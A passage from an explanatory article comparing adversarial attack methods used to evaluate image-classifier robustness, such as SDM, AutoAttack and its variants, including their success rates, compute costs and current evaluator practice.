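On eight CIFAR networks, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but SDM needed only 15% to 20% of the computation. AutoAttack was stronger on six of the eight networks. Replacing AutoAttack's APGD parts with SDM raised its average success rate by 0.41 points, more than might be expected from changing one component in a set of attacks that already succeeds on most vulnerable images. No independent group seems to have repeated these tests yet.

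### Other challengers to AutoAttack

An attack based on constraint relaxation, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, has a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models and uses less computation, according to its inventors. With so many models, the result is less likely to reflect a lucky choice of networks, but the figure is again the inventors' own, and AttackBench's published list does not include the attack.

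Earlier work tried to improve on AutoAttack by organising the search better. Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) used successful attacks on a model to choose later starting directions, and stopped spending iterations on images that seemed too hard to attack. AutoAE (2022) built its set of attacks automatically by repeatedly adding the attack and number of iterations that gave the largest improvement for the computation required.

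### What evaluators run now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use quite different tests. Durgule relied on PGD alone, Pan used AutoAttack for the final results, and Zou and colleagues added AutoAttack as a check on PGD. Liu and colleagues describe PGD and APGD as almost universal benchmarks for robustness, but do not include ACG among their main baselines.

Computing time is an important reason not to run the full AutoAttack. On one large ImageNet model, Liu and colleagues measured 111.92 hours for AutoAttack and 3.12 hours for SDM on a single GPU. AutoAttack broke 70.52% of images and SDM broke 70.31%. They skipped AutoAttack on the other five ImageNet models because it took so long.

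Running only some of AutoAttack's attacks takes less compute. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD alone gave nearly the same robust accuracy as the full AutoAttack on the models from Carmon et al. and Ding et al., but overstated it by almost 14 percentage points on the model from Xiao et al. A reduced test is therefore reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but much riskier for a new defence whose gradients no one has checked.

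Cinà and colleagues urge evaluators to inspect the implementation of any attack before trusting its results. They are particularly concerned about robustness tests for regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, because a faulty attack could make a vulnerable system appear to meet the requirements.
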